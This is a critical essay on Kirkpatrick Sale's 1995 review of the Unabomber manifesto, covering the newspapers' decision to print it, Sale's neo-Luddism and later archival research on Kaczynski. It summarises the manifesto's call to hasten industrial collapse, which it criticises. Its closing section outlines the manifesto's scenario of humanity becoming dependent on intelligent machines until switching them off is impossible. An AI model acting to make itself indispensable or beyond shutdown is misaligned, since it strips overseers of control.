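# Kirkpatrick Sale's 1995 Essay on the Unabomber Manifesto

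## Sale, the Unabomber and the decision facing two newspapers

In September 1995 the American writer Kirkpatrick Sale published "Unabomber's Secret Treatise: Is There Method in His Madness?" in The Nation, a left-wing weekly. The essay, dated September 25, discussed "Industrial Society and Its Future", a manifesto of about 35,000 words against modern technology that few of the magazine's readers had seen in full. The manifesto's author was the serial bomber whom the FBI called the Unabomber. He was still unidentified, and he had promised to stop killing people if a major newspaper printed it. Sale considered the manifesto's central criticism of industrial technology crucial, but he thought it was poorly argued and the bombings were mad. His agreement with that criticism was unsurprising, since he had just published a sympathetic history of the Luddites, who broke machines.

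### The bombings and the offer

The first bomb went off in the Chicago area on May 25, 1978, and injured a university security guard. Investigators later based the name "Unabomber" on the early targets, listed in Time (2013) as universities and airlines. By September 1995, sixteen bombs had killed three people and injured 23, according to McFadden (1995), *Times and The Washington Post Grant Mail Bomber's Demand*, published the day the manifesto appeared. The FBI's short official history, *The Unabomber* (2008), gives the number injured as 24. The later victims included professors of computer science, an advertising executive and a timber lobbyist.

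For most of those years the bomber did not explain his attacks. On April 20, 1995, the day after the bombing of the federal building in Oklahoma City, he mailed four letters and another bomb, which killed the timber lobbyist Gilbert Murray a few days later. In a letter to The New York Times, he offered to give up terrorism if a widely read publication would print a manuscript he was writing. Copies of the finished manuscript reached the Times, The Washington Post and the magazine Penthouse in late June. He signed himself "FC" and wrote as if for a group, but the FBI believed he was one man.

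The Unabomber required one of the two newspapers to run the whole text within three months and a shorter sequel in each of the next three years. In return he would stop "terrorism", by which he meant attacks intended to injure or kill people, but he reserved the right to sabotage property. If both newspapers refused, Penthouse could have the manuscript, but in that case he would kill one more person.

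Both McFadden and the Los Angeles Times' *Papers Publish Unabomber's Manuscript* give Sunday, September 24 as the deadline the newspapers worked to. That date fits a period of ninety days, whereas three months from the end of June would have ended on about September 29.

### Whether to print

Donald Graham, publisher of the Post, and Arthur Sulzberger Jr., publisher of the Times, agreed early on to make the decision together. On August 2 both papers ran excerpts of about 3,000 words, the parts their editors thought newsworthy. On September 13 the two men met Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI director Louis Freeh for the second time in three months. Reno and Freeh recommended printing the whole manifesto for reasons of public safety. Sulzberger insisted afterwards that the government had never ordered anything and that he and Graham had made the choice themselves.

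Neither publisher claimed that the text deserved the space. Sulzberger defended the decision by arguing that the papers had little to lose. If the killing stopped, that was "a pretty good deal", and if it continued, they would have lost only the cost of the newsprint. Federal and private experts had also told the publishers that the bomber tended to keep his word.

Critics worried that publishing the manifesto would encourage others to use violence to get into print. Everette Dennis, who ran a media studies center at Columbia University, told the Los Angeles Times that the papers had let a terrorist take them hostage and that the television networks could expect similar demands. Robert Blackmore, a retired journalism professor, called it giving in to blackmail and said there was no guarantee the blackmailer wouldn't demand more. The press critic Rem Rieder, quoted in Poynter (2015), compared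 it to "turning over a newspaper at gunpoint." The forensic psychologist Reid Meloy predicted that publication would have no effect on the bombings.

On the question of precedent, Sulzberger said that newsrooms get threats all the time and would go on handing them to the police and printing nothing. Very few people who make threats have seventeen years of bombings behind them. There had been a similar case in 1976, when the Post, the Times and two other newspapers printed a statement by Croatian nationalists who were holding the passengers of a hijacked plane. A day after the manifesto was published, Jim Freeman of the FBI also compared the decision to a hostage negotiation, saying in the Los Angeles Times (1995) that the police often make concessions to a hostage taker while they negotiate. He admitted that nobody could be sure the bomber would stop.

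Investigators also wanted the manifesto in print because a reader might recognize the writing, a reason the publishers' joint statement did not mention. Joe Enloe, the Sacramento police lieutenant in charge of the Murray case, gave this reason openly at the time. According to the Society of Former Special Agents of the FBI's *Teamwork in the UNABOMB Case*, the agents on the task force overwhelmingly saw publication as a tactical move that could lead a reader to identify the bomber. The FBI also gives this hope as the reason for the recommendation to publish. Hindsight may have shifted the emphasis a little, since a reader did recognize the writing.

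The manifesto came out on Tuesday, September 19, 1995, as an eight-page insert in all 850,000 copies of the Post. The two papers split the cost of $30,000 to $40,000. The Times did not print the manifesto, although many later accounts say it did. The Times could produce such a section only on Sundays, when circulation was much larger, and apparently neither paper wanted the text in a Sunday edition.

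### The brother's suspicion

Thousands of people sent the FBI names. The correct one came from David Kaczynski, a social worker in Schenectady, New York, whose estranged older brother Ted had once been a mathematics professor and now lived alone in Montana. According to A&E, David credits his wife with noticing how closely the manifesto resembled a 23-page essay Ted had written in 1971. The phrase "sphere of human freedom", which occurs in both, later caught an FBI agent's attention as well. According to *Unabomber Arrested* (Maclean's, 1996), David had gone through his brother's old papers before their mother put the family's house up for sale.

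David Kaczynski took months to decide whether to report his brother Ted. He and his wife first had a private investigator and a former FBI behavioral expert look into their suspicions, and a lawyer took the family's concerns to the FBI only in January 1996. FBI analysts compared Ted's letters and papers with the manifesto and concluded that one person had almost certainly written both. This conclusion, together with what agents knew about the bombings and Ted's life, was enough for a search warrant.

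Agents arrested Ted Kaczynski at his cabin near Lincoln, Montana, on April 3, 1996. He was 53, while the FBI had been looking for a man in his forties in Northern California. The agents found journals describing the crimes and a live bomb ready for mailing. The bomb makes it hard to say whether Sulzberger would have won his bet. There were no attacks after publication, but Kaczynski was arrested only six and a half months later. He had also reserved the right to sabotage, so having a bomb did not in itself break his promise. He pleaded guilty in January 1998.

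### Sale and the Luddites

None of this was known when Sale wrote his essay. He was 58, a contributing editor of The Nation, and had written books on the student left of the 1960s, decentralized government and Columbus. His newest book, *Rebels Against the Future* (1995), was about the Luddites. In January 1995, he smashed a computer with a sledgehammer on stage at a forum held by the magazine Utne Reader. Bauerlein (1996) observed in *The Luddites are Back* that no police came, whereas the British state had sent 14,000 soldiers against the original Luddites.

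Those Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s to resist the factory system. Their targets included gig mills and shearing frames, which did the work of skilled cloth finishers. Books & Culture describes the attacks of 1811 to 1813 as local affairs that had no national organization and left no lasting movement or creed. For most of the time since, "Luddite" has meant someone with an irrational fear of machines.

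Sale thought this unjust. He told Kupfer (1996), in *An Interview with Kirkpatrick Sale*, that the Luddites wanted to keep a life they already had, not return to an earlier one. They lived in villages that largely supported themselves, he said, and wanted to stay out of factories full of machines they could not control. In his book he dwells on the songs and gardens of the cottage weavers, though he concedes that they often worked in damp and crowded rooms.

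Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, had taken up the name before him, publishing "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto" in the Utne Reader of March/April 1990. She had just finished a book about people made ill by pesticides, asbestos, radiation or medical devices, and she saw some likeness between their situation and the Luddites'. In *technology is political*, Glendinning (2012) also named the anti-nuclear movement and two older critics of technology, Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul, among her inspirations.

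Her argument, available in full at The Anarchist Library as *Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990), rests on three principles. First, neo-Luddites oppose only the technologies that destroy lives and communities or that grow out of a worldview in which progress means more machines and more goods. Second, all technologies are political rather than neutral, because people build them to serve particular interests. Third, nobody can judge a technology by its convenience to the user. A writer may be unable to do without a word processor even though the electronics plant has poisoned its workers.

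Glendinning's program is much more drastic than her first principle suggests. She wanted to dismantle nuclear, chemical, electromagnetic and computer technologies, along with genetic engineering and television. She proposed replacing them with solar, wind and water power under community control, and with tools simple enough for their users to understand and help design. It is fair to ask how much modern technology she would have accepted. But she described no violence against people, and she thought the most necessary change was one of worldview.

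Sale summarized these notes with admiration in a long survey, which circulates on The Anarchist Library as *The Neo-Luddites*. His version of the first principle leaves out the sentence in which Glendinning denies being against technology and keeps only the opposition. The omission is small, and he does mention the new technologies she hoped for, but that sentence was the most important one for a movement with the Luddites' reputation to keep.

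Sale defined neo-Luddism very broadly. He described a spectrum with groups of victims of a single product at one end and philosophical critics of industrial society further along. Between them he placed campaigners against nuclear power, opponents of projects such as the supersonic airliner, French farmers who blocked roads over a trade agreement, and Indian villagers who resisted a dam. He also included "ecotage", the sabotage of logging and construction equipment by environmentalists. Most of these people fought the companies behind the machines without attacking the machines themselves, but Sale counted them all as heirs of the Luddites because they were defending a way of life against industry.

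Sale admitted to Kupfer that few of them would have used the word, but he hoped they might come to wear it with pride, as Quakers had done with what began as an insult. He put their number at many tens of millions. That figure includes anyone uneasy about technology, from people who had lost a job to automation to people who merely disliked new gadgets, and there is no reason to think that most of them shared Sale's wish to be rid of industrial civilization. What he said a modern Luddite would do was fairly mild. A community would decide democratically which technologies to accept, after weighing their economic, social and environmental costs.

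### A copy from the FBI

Sale's interests made him an obvious person to ask about an anonymous tract against industrial society. During the summer of 1995 the FBI gave copies of the manifesto to dozens of university professors. The Spokesman-Review's *Fbi Turns To Academia For Unabomber Leads* (1995) reported that the Bureau hoped one of them would recognize a former student or colleague. Agents also questioned leftists and anarchists along the West Coast. Sale was not a professor, but FBI agents brought him a copy too, and The Nation's *April 3, 1996* (2015) confirms that the Bureau asked him to review it. He could not tell them who had written it, but he was able to write about it while the public had only the August excerpts.

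Sale finished the essay before Graham and Sulzberger announced their decision, and he used part of it to argue what they should do. He knew nothing about the Unabomber beyond the bombings, the letters and the manifesto. Ted Kaczynski had not yet been publicly identified, so readers could not use his cabin or family history to explain the ideas away or glamorize them.

The issue reached newsstands a week before its cover date, just as the manifesto was coming off the presses. On September 19 the Los Angeles Times was already quoting the essay in its report on the decision to print, so most people who read Sale's advice to the two publishers did so after the publishers had decided.

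## What the essay argues

### The case for printing

Sale thought the newspapers should print the manifesto and did not accept that doing so would set a dangerous precedent. He saw no cause or hostage at stake, and he thought anyone who tried the same threat again would look laughable. He also thought the text was too dull to win converts. Editors "needn't worry about the propaganda effect", he wrote, because the manifesto was a "woodenly written term paper" that few readers would stay awake for. Fifth Estate's *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society* (1996) quoted this passage.

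Sale's point about hostages is weak. The bomber held nobody captive, but he had threatened to kill again, so some unknown person's life did depend on the answer. He also had a cause, which Sale largely shared. Sale's point about imitators is stronger, because they would seldom have had a record like the bomber's to back their threats.

Sale understandably found the prose dull. The manifesto has paragraphs numbered up to 232, followed by 36 endnotes, and it often sends the reader back to earlier paragraphs. But people will look at a dull text if its author is famous for killing, as FC (1995) recognizes in *Industrial Society and Its Future*. He admits that few people would have read "a sober essay" by an unknown writer, and says that to make a lasting impression "we've had to kill people." So he agreed with Sale that the text was not entertaining. Bauerlein noted in March 1996 that an unauthorized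 edition had reached the best-seller lists, though Fifth Estate believed that few people had read more than excerpts in the press.

In the manifesto's section on strategy, the bomber prefers "a small core of deeply committed people" to the shallow support of a majority, so a wide readership was not his main aim. Committed readers will put up with wooden prose. Barnett (2015), in *20 Years Later*, describes an audience of current and would-be environmental extremists that has grown since the manifesto went online.

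Sale wanted the manifesto to be heard. He called its dullness "a shame" because he thought its main point, that industrialism has been a "disaster for the human race", was "absolutely crucial". A dull text can still have an important message, and readers can learn that message from a good summary. Sale wrote his essay partly to supply one, separating the sound ideas from the errant ones. But his two arguments for printing the manifesto weaken each other. If hardly anyone finished it, printing it would do little to spread the crucial point, and the main reason left for printing it would be to stop the killing. If many people took in its ideas, from the text or from summaries, they could take in the errant ones too.

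### The manifesto in five steps

Sale reduces the manifesto to a five-step argument that rests on a psychological claim. According to FC, people need to go through the "power process" of setting themselves goals, working for them and reaching at least some of them, and most also need some autonomy in doing so. FC argues that because earning a living in an industrial society takes little more than obedience, people fill their time with "surrogate activities", such as sport, climbing the corporate ladder and most scientific research, which they would not miss if they had to work hard and resourcefully to survive.

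**The size of the system restricts freedom.** FC defines freedom as control, alone or in a small group, over "the life-and-death issues of one's existence", by which he means food, clothing, shelter and defense. Someone who depends on a distant employer, a power company and a food inspector has little freedom of this kind, even if the law protects his right to vote and speak. FC considers constitutional rights useful but limited, because he thinks they serve the social machine more than the individual.

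**The industrial system has to restrict freedom, and nobody can reform it.** Factories need workers who follow instructions, and bureaucracies need rigid rules. When a decision affects a million people, each person has, on average, a one-millionth share in making it. FC adds "principles of history" to argue that reform must fail. A small change to a long-term trend soon wears off, while a change large enough to last will alter the whole society unpredictably. Reformers will therefore either attempt too little or become frightened and back down.

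FC concedes that the principle about small changes is "almost a tautology", which is a serious weakness. He says that a small change that seems permanent must have pushed the trend in the direction it was already going. He sets aside the American Revolution in the same way, saying it only hurried along a British movement toward representative government. A critic who pointed to a successful reform would presumably get the same answer, so it is hard to see what could count against the principle.

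**New technology tightens control.** FC compares technology to a strong man who keeps demanding land from a weaker neighbor. Each time they compromise on half of what he asked for, until he owns everything. FC argues that reformers can't keep up, because surveillance, propaganda and genetic engineering all advance at once, and because reformers relax after a victory while scientists go on working. FC also explains how a series of improvements could leave people worse off. A chess player is glad when a grandmaster suggests one good move, but if the grandmaster suggests every move, there is no point in playing.

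**The system may fail within 40 to 100 years.** FC believes it is struggling with crime, depression, rebellion and other human behavior that it cannot yet manage. If it gains control over people quickly enough, it will probably survive and human freedom will mostly vanish; otherwise it will break down.

**The system's opponents should hasten its collapse and spread an ideology.** FC wants them to increase social stress and prepare people to destroy the factories and burn the technical books once the system is weak. FC admits that many people will die if the breakdown is sudden, since the world cannot feed its population without advanced technology, but replies that a later collapse of a larger system would be worse, that freedom and dignity may matter more than a long life, and that the system's survival might cause just as much suffering. Only the first reply gives a reason to hurry, and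 it depends on the collapse being likely anyway.

### What Sale admired

Sale singles out three passages for praise. In one, FC writes that the system "does not and cannot exist to satisfy human needs" and that people must change their behavior to suit it. FC says the system feeds people because it could not function if they starved. When it needs technicians, "a chorus of voices exhorts kids to study science", and nobody asks whether the children hate it. FC blames technology for this, not ideology. Sale supports FC by quoting the writer L. Sprague de Camp, who thought that bank clerks in Chicago, Tokyo and Moscow lived much more like one another than like anyone a thousand years earlier.

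De Camp's comparison is good, but it shows only that machines shape daily life, which few people would deny. The larger claim is hard to test. FC grants that the system satisfies many human needs, then explains nearly all of these cases as serving the system's own advantage. Someone could describe the same facts differently, for example by saying that farmers grow food because people want to eat.

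Another passage attacks "technophiles", the people who expect science to end poverty and disease. FC calls them naive because large changes, even good ones, set off long chains of further changes that nobody can foresee. He expects genetically engineered crops, for instance, to let the population keep growing, causing crowding and therefore stress and aggression. Since the Industrial Revolution, he says, technology has created problems far faster than it has solved them. He does not try to count the problems on either side, and his opening paragraph acknowledges one very large gain, the increase in life expectancy in advanced countries. If large changes are so unpredictable, that is also a reason to fear the revolution he recommends. He accepts this risk, but it seems at least as reckless as the one he accuses the technophiles of taking.

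The third passage has the most interesting argument, which is that a technology people are at first free to refuse can become compulsory. FC's main example is the car. When cars first appear, nobody has to own one, and those who do can go faster and farther without making walkers worse off. Then so many people buy cars that the authorities have to introduce traffic laws, licenses and insurance, and walkers have to wait at lights. Cities spread out, until most people no longer live within walking distance of their jobs and shops. Someone who would prefer not to drive now has to, or must take public transportation, which FC thinks leaves him with even less control over his movements. Other people's purchases, in which he had no say, changed the place he lives in, even though nobody ordered him to buy a car.

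In the passage that Sale quotes, FC applies this reasoning to technologies that act on the mind. If most children go through a program that makes them enthusiastic about studying, a child whose parents refuse it will know less than the others and be unable to get a job. If enough people take a harmless treatment that relieves stress, the system can put more pressure on everyone, and those who refused the treatment will suffer. FC suspects that mass entertainment has already had a similar effect. Elsewhere he imagines people leaving more and more decisions to intelligent machines, because the machines make better ones, until switching them off "would amount to suicide."

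The car example is convincing because most readers can check it against their own town. The study program example is also plausible, since employers compare applicants with one another. The entertainment example is more speculative, because FC gives no evidence that employers or governments demanded more of people once they had television. He words the general claim carefully, saying only that an optional technology "does not necessarily" stay optional. This is a reason to consider how a technology affects people who don't want it, but it doesn't show that people are helpless, because a city can still decide where to allow houses and how many buses to run. To argue that such decisions can't help, FC has to rely on his claim that reforms never last.

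### What Sale objected to

Sale complains about the manifesto's academic jargon and pop psychology. The Los Angeles Times' *Perspective on the Unabomber* (1995), an opinion piece published the day after the manifesto and apparently also by Sale, compares the style to that of a college sophomore who has read only social psychology and Chinese politics. The joke has some basis, since FC quotes a book on Chinese political thought when he explains what he means by freedom.

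Sale also considered the manifesto's attacks on leftism irrelevant. They take up about a fifth of the numbered paragraphs, including most of the opening pages, where FC attributes the politics of feminists, animal rights activists and others to feelings of inferiority. FC also expects leftists to join any rebellious movement, take it over, and keep modern technology as a source of collective power, which matters to someone planning a revolution. But a reader could skip all of these paragraphs and still follow the case against technology, so Sale seems to be right on this point. He was also writing in a left-wing magazine, whose readers might well have stopped at the manifesto's opening pages.

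Sale also faults the author for not mentioning "the long Luddistic strain in Western thought" or critics of technology in that tradition, such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul. FC says he has confined himself to neglected subjects and those on which he has "something new to say". Sale was unlikely to agree that the subject was neglected, since he was a historian of the Luddites.

Sale disputes FC's idea of revolution at greatest length. In the passage that The Nation reprinted in 2015, he says he "would agree" that reform is not enough to make a lasting change in the direction of any important aspect of a society. He adds, more cautiously, "I might even agree that in certain circumstances therefore 'revolution is necessary.'" (The manifesto's wording is "revolution is required".) But he then says he cannot work out what kind of revolution FC has in mind.

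Sale agrees much more firmly with the manifesto's diagnosis than with its claim that revolution is necessary. He calls its central point "absolutely crucial" without qualification, and the Los Angeles Times article counts its writer among the many who believe that industrial society threatens to cause social disarray, economic collapse and environmental disaster. The article adds that very few people share the bomber's belief that killing could bring that society down. Sale qualifies his agreement about revolution with "might" and "certain circumstances", and quoting him as simply agreeing that it is necessary leaves out both qualifications.

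Still, Sale conceded a good deal. His use of "therefore" shows he accepted that if reform cannot produce lasting change, anyone who wants such change has to look for something stronger. He did not say in the passage which circumstances he meant. He later recommended choosing technologies democratically, which most people would call reform.

Sale found FC's revolution incoherent because FC insists that it need not involve an armed uprising and even imagines a "gradual and painless disintegration" of the industrial system. Sale called this "a somewhat peculiar position" for a man who had been killing and injuring people. He also pointed out that FC talks of smashing the system's remnants beyond repair and takes the French and Russian revolutions as models, "both pretty bloody affairs". The objection is a good one, but Sale overstates the contrast. The endnote about a painless disintegration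 calls it only remotely conceivable and says that "we'll be very lucky" if it happens. FC says he does not know whether the revolution will be violent, although he had already decided to use violence himself.

Sale supported deep ecology, the view that other species and natural systems have value apart from their use to humans, and he disliked the way the manifesto brings in nature. FC says that an ideology needs something to be for as well as against, and he proposes wild nature, partly because it is beautiful and popular. He also wonders whether a religion of nature might help the cause, though he advises against bringing in religion unless one really believes in it. Sale called this appeal to nature "entirely utilitarian" and said that the author had only the "faintest grasp of the principles of ecology". In those pages, FC does discuss nature mainly as something that will attract followers.

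Sale also complained that the author never mentions the likelihood "that the complex industrial house of cards will not hold". This seems to conflict with his own summary, in which the system may fail within a century. Perhaps he meant that FC expects the system to fail because of human behavior and says too little about ecological limits.

Sale's last objection is that FC gives no picture of the society that would follow. FC answers that nobody can design a society on paper and expect it to work as planned, and that his aim is only to destroy the existing one. Yet he is certain that most people would live close to nature, as peasants, herdsmen, fishermen or hunters, and he expects local communities to gain autonomy. If he can predict that much, it is fair to ask him about disease, hunger and war as well. He is asking people to accept a collapse in which many would die, so they have good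 reason to want an answer.

### Two portraits and a warning

Near the end of the essay, Sale describes the unknown author in two ways. He first presents him as "a rational and serious man", deeply committed to his cause and "prescient" about the kind of society he lives in, and then as a narrow and humorless man with a somewhat "incoherent" mind and many old hatreds. Fifth Estate objected that these descriptions did not fit together. I see no reason why they shouldn't, since plenty of people notice a real problem and then reason badly about it. Sale admires the author's observations and directs most of his criticism at what the author did with them.

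Sale closes with his own warning that society is heading for a catastrophic breakdown unless people heed the manifesto's central message and act on it. He offers this to the two publishers as a further reason to print the manifesto, though he does not expect them to believe it.

### Why he condemned the bombings

Sale calls the bombings "simple madness" on tactical grounds. He says that killing and maiming people does not normally spread ideas, and that for most of the campaign nobody knew what the bomber's ideas were. The Los Angeles Times article likewise describes the belief that killings could bring down industrial society as "not an insane perception, really," but "not very sensible, either." Sale used similar reasoning about the original Luddites when Chepesiuk interviewed him. He said they had the support of the population while they attacked machinery and began to lose it when they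 turned to violence against people.

Sale also condemns the bombings on moral grounds, describing the author in the second portrait as "amoral, not to say cold-blooded" about terrorism, but he argues only for the tactical objection. This was risky because the tactical argument depends on violence failing to spread ideas. By the time Sale wrote, the bombings had already brought the manifesto to him and given him a reason to urge two national newspapers to print it. They had spread the bomber's ideas, however few people those ideas would persuade. An argument that killing these people was wrong would have held up whether or not the bombings worked.

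Sale may have thought that readers of The Nation did not need to hear that murder is wrong, but he did use moral language about technology. In another article for the magazine that year, excerpted in a collection of predictions at Elon University, he called for resistance to the industrial system based on "moral principles" and "moral revulsion". The Los Angeles Times article ends with an appeal to readers to pay less attention to the means by which terrorists express their reasoning (in this case, sixteen bombs) and more to the conditions that produce that reasoning.

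## How Sale's reading compares with later research

Sale had only the manifesto to work from when he tried to infer who its author was, what he had read and why he killed. Later researchers also had the journals, drafts and unpublished essays that the FBI took from Kaczynski's cabin after his arrest. The University of Michigan opened its collection of his papers, which includes copies of much of this material, in 2000. Pennsylvania Western University has had a second collection since 2021, donated by James Fitzgerald, a forensic linguist and former FBI agent who worked on the case.

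### The author

Sale took the manifesto's author for a C+ student of social psychology whose intellectual development had stopped in college. He was badly wrong about the man's career. Kaczynski entered Harvard at sixteen, earned a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Michigan in 1967 and then taught at Berkeley. Fifth Estate dates his resignation to January 20, 1969. The Nation, Sale's own magazine, now introduces him as a Harvard-educated mathematician in *What We're Still Getting Wrong About the Unabomber*.

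Kaczynski's ability in mathematics does not rule out Sale's description of him as a C+ student of social psychology. Kaczynski had no training in the subject and took much of his view of human nature from popular science. The publisher's summary of Fleming's *Anti-Tech* (2026), due out on December 15, calls him a "rogue social scientist" who joined ideas from psychology and the study of animal behavior into a Darwinian critique of technology. That description is kinder than Sale's, but it also links him to social science.

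The dates contradict the idea that Kaczynski had stopped developing in college. He graduated from Harvard in 1962, but the books behind the manifesto's main ideas came out in English between 1964 and 1975, and he was writing essays on technology and freedom throughout the 1970s. His prose may still have been that of a term paper, but he formed the argument after college.

Sale's description of "a rational and serious man" has held up better. After the arrest, Kaczynski's lawyers argued, over his vehement objections, that the bombings came from serious mental illness, and a psychiatrist provisionally diagnosed schizophrenia. The prosecutors called him sane but said that his ideology covered up a desire for revenge. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism* (2024), Fleming accepts neither account. Kaczynski did seek help for depression, anxiety and insomnia, but Fleming finds little evidence of delusions.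 He cites the legal scholar Michael Mello, who corresponded extensively with Kaczynski and concluded that he was "a chillingly sane bomber." Sale used the phrase "simple madness" to judge the tactics, and in that sense it is still defensible.

### What Kaczynski had read

Sale inferred from the missing names that the author did not know the earlier critics of technology. Sean Fleming, a political theorist then at Cambridge, tested that inference in 2021 in the first extensive study of Kaczynski's ideology. He used the papers in Michigan, including a "secret" set of footnotes that Kaczynski had left out of the manifesto the Post printed. UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) reported his main finding, that Kaczynski's ideas come chiefly from three academics: the French philosopher Jacques Ellul, the British zoologist Desmond Morris and the American psychologist Martin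 Seligman.

Ellul's *The Technological Society* supplied much of the manifesto's picture of technology as one system that grows by its own logic and makes people adapt to it. Some of the manifesto's attack on leftism also comes from Ellul, although he was on the left himself.

Much of the manifesto's psychology comes from Morris. He compared people in cities to zoo animals, whose keepers provide everything they need to survive, so they have to find something else to do. He called these pursuits "survival-substitute activities", a concept very close to Kaczynski's "surrogate activities".

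Kaczynski's idea of the power process combined Morris's idea that animals struggle to get enough stimulation with Seligman's work on "learned helplessness". Seligman and his colleagues gave dogs electric shocks that they could not escape. Many of the dogs later made no attempt to avoid shocks that they could have escaped, apparently because they had learned that nothing they did mattered. Seligman thought something similar happened in human depression. The claim that people need to make efforts and see them succeed is close to Seligman's view, but experiments on dogs can't support the broader claim that industrial society as a whole prevents this.

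Sale's complaint about "pop psychology" was therefore quite perceptive, and his complaint about ignorance was half right. Kaczynski had read Ellul closely, but he read Lewis Mumford, the other critic whose absence Sale particularly noted, only after sending off the manuscript. He also read Paul Goodman, one of several other writers whose ideas Sale saw paralleled in the text, only after that point. There is no evidence that he ever read Rachel Carson or E. F. Schumacher. The manifesto cites Eric Hoffer's *The True Believer*, so Kaczynski did know of Hoffer.

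The absence of certain writers' names from the manifesto was weak evidence that its author did not know their work, because he was hiding from the FBI and had good reason not to list the books that mattered most to him. Sale could fairly say that the manifesto failed to acknowledge a tradition, but he could not tell from the text whether its author knew that tradition.

Sale also guessed that the paper Fifth Estate had influenced the author most. Fifth Estate checked its subscription list and its file of rejected manuscripts and found no sign of him. It also pointed out that the manifesto shared neither its language nor its strategy, and that Fifth Estate constantly quoted the tradition Sale accused the bomber of neglecting. These checks could not rule out that he had bought a copy in a shop or borrowed one from a friend. But Fleming's research suggests that the paper contributed little,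 because he traces the manifesto's three signature concepts (the power process, surrogate activities and oversocialization) to scientists. Oversocialization appears to come from the French biologist René Dubos.

Kaczynski read radical journals, including the Earth First! Journal and Live Wild or Die, and apparently used Live Wild or Die to choose some of his targets. But he said he had not heard of the group Earth First! until about 1987, nine years after the first bomb. Fleming acknowledges that writers can forget or play down their influences, but he found nothing in the archives that contradicted Kaczynski's account of his reading.

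### Whether he was an environmentalist

Fleming has since thoroughly examined Sale's statement that the author "is no environmentalist." He took up the question because environmental activists often destroy property but almost never kill anyone. He cites Michael Loadenthal's study of 11,562 illegal incidents linked to the environmental and animal rights movements between 1973 and 2010. Only four were fatal attacks, and Kaczynski committed three of them. The fourth was the murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn by an animal rights activist, who said he was protecting Muslims. The evidence that environmentalists kill people therefore depends heavily on how one classifies Kaczynski.

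Fleming counts an ideology as environmentalist if it is centrally concerned with ecology or nonhuman nature. Since people can argue endlessly over a definition, he also compares Kaczynski's ideas with three recognized families of green thought: radical environmentalism, green anarchism and the ecology of the far right. He examines whether Kaczynski's concepts fit together in the same way as those of each family, and whether Kaczynski took his ideas from it. He finds only weak connections on both, and suggests that Kaczynski's ideology might be "a second or third cousin of environmentalism".

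Two of the differences matter most for Sale's claim. Radical environmentalists tend to see nature as a community of species that depend on one another, and many hold all life sacred. Kaczynski saw a violent struggle for survival, and he used that picture to present his own violence as natural. He also objected to technology mainly because human beings had not evolved to live with it. In paragraph 139, FC concedes that environmental problems may one day be solved by "a rational, comprehensive plan". Most environmentalists would welcome such a plan, but Kaczynski would still have wanted to destroy the system, because he believed that managing nature and people takes away their wildness and freedom.

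This strongly supports Sale's conclusion. Barnett disagrees and finds radical environmentalist rhetoric in the manifesto. The rhetoric is certainly there, but a writer doesn't have to be an environmentalist to appeal to environmentalists.

However, Fleming rejects Sale's reason, which was that the appeal to nature was "entirely utilitarian". In February 1969, long before he was promoting a revolution, Kaczynski wrote to The Wilderness Society that wild land managed for recreation would "not really be wild at all". In a 1979 essay, he cited the environmental historian Roderick Nash and defined wildness as whatever organized society does not control. The manifesto calls the same idea "wild nature".

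A 1978 journal entry looks worse for Sale's reading. In it, Kaczynski rejects nature worship and admits to throwing cans in parts of the woods that are "of no use to me". Prosecutors quoted the entry against him. Fleming compares it with *The Monkey Wrench Gang*, a favorite novel among radical environmentalists, in which Edward Abbey's saboteurs litter roads they never wanted built. The comparison is ingenious, but Abbey's characters litter on principle, while Kaczynski seems mostly to have been saying that he didn't care.

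Fleming argues persuasively that Kaczynski meant what he wrote about wild nature. But the same papers give some support to Sale's word "utilitarian". In a 2004 letter, Kaczynski said he preferred abandoned land, even land ravaged by logging or mining, to a national park, because a person there could hunt, build a shelter and "get off the leash". He valued wildness largely for the freedom it gave people, and a deep ecologist such as Sale could reasonably object to that. But Kaczynski wrote in another letter that he had reverence for the whole of life on Earth, so he did not value nature only for its use to people.

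Kaczynski also saw environmentalists as potential recruits, though he loved the woods himself. In the 1970s he corresponded with Friends of the Earth, hoping to meet people who shared his views on technology. Later he wrote an essay urging Earth First! to give at least half the space in its journal to subjects such as genetic engineering, computers and propaganda.

### Ecological damage and collapse

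Fifth Estate accused Sale of reading the manifesto carelessly. Sale had written that its author gave only "a passing glance" to environmental disasters and never mentioned that industrial society was likely to collapse. Sale's second claim is false as stated, since the manifesto mentions a possible breakdown as early as its second paragraph.

The charge about environmental disasters is fairer, since the manifesto gives them little space. But Sale was wrong to treat this as simple neglect, and he left out FC's explanation. In paragraph 5, FC says that he has written "very little about environmental degradation" because well-developed movements already deal with it, and adds that he considers it highly important. He does return to the subject in places such as paragraph 169, which spends a few sentences on the ozone layer, the greenhouse effect and the population explosion.

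Fifth Estate went further and placed the bomber close to deep ecology, or at least to a misanthropic version of it, because he seemed to approve of putting wild nature above human economic welfare. Archival evidence weakens this link, because it shows that Kaczynski had not heard of Arne Naess, the philosopher who founded deep ecology, until after his arrest.

### The explanation for the bombings

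Sale also said that the author never explains the bombings. But FC does explain them in paragraph 96, where he admits that he killed people to get an audience. He is discussing why freedom of the press is of little use to ordinary citizens, and he adds that even the readers of a peacefully published essay would soon have forgotten it amid the mass of media material.

Fifth Estate pointed out that this last point undermines the rest. If readers forget whatever they read because the media bury it, they will forget a bomber's essay too, or remember only the bombs. The paper also said the paragraph sounded like a rationalization, long after the event, for "some wayward grudge killings".

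Kaczynski's journal supports that suspicion. On April 6, 1971, seven years before the first bomb, he wrote that his motive was "simply personal revenge" and that he did not expect to accomplish anything by it, so publicity for a manuscript cannot have been the original plan. Fleming points out that in the same entry Kaczynski directed the revenge at the scientific and bureaucratic establishment for what it was doing to freedom, so the motive was political as well as personal. Kaczynski's ideology also helps explain why he sent the bombs to scientists and executives instead of people he had quarreled with. Sale missed the publicity explanation, which was in the text, but it accounts at most for the end of the campaign.

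### The paragraphs on intelligent machines

Sale's essay does not discuss paragraphs 171 to 178, which later became some of the best-known in the manifesto. In them, FC considers what the future would look like if industrial society survived and solved its problems. FC supposes that computer scientists build machines that can do everything better than people, so that nobody needs to work. In that case, either the machines make their own decisions or some people keep control of them.

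In the first case, he says, nobody can guess how the machines would behave, and humanity would be at their mercy. He expects people to become dependent on the machines gradually, rather than hand over power deliberately or have the machines seize it. Switching the machines off would then be suicidal, because running society would have become too complex for any human being.

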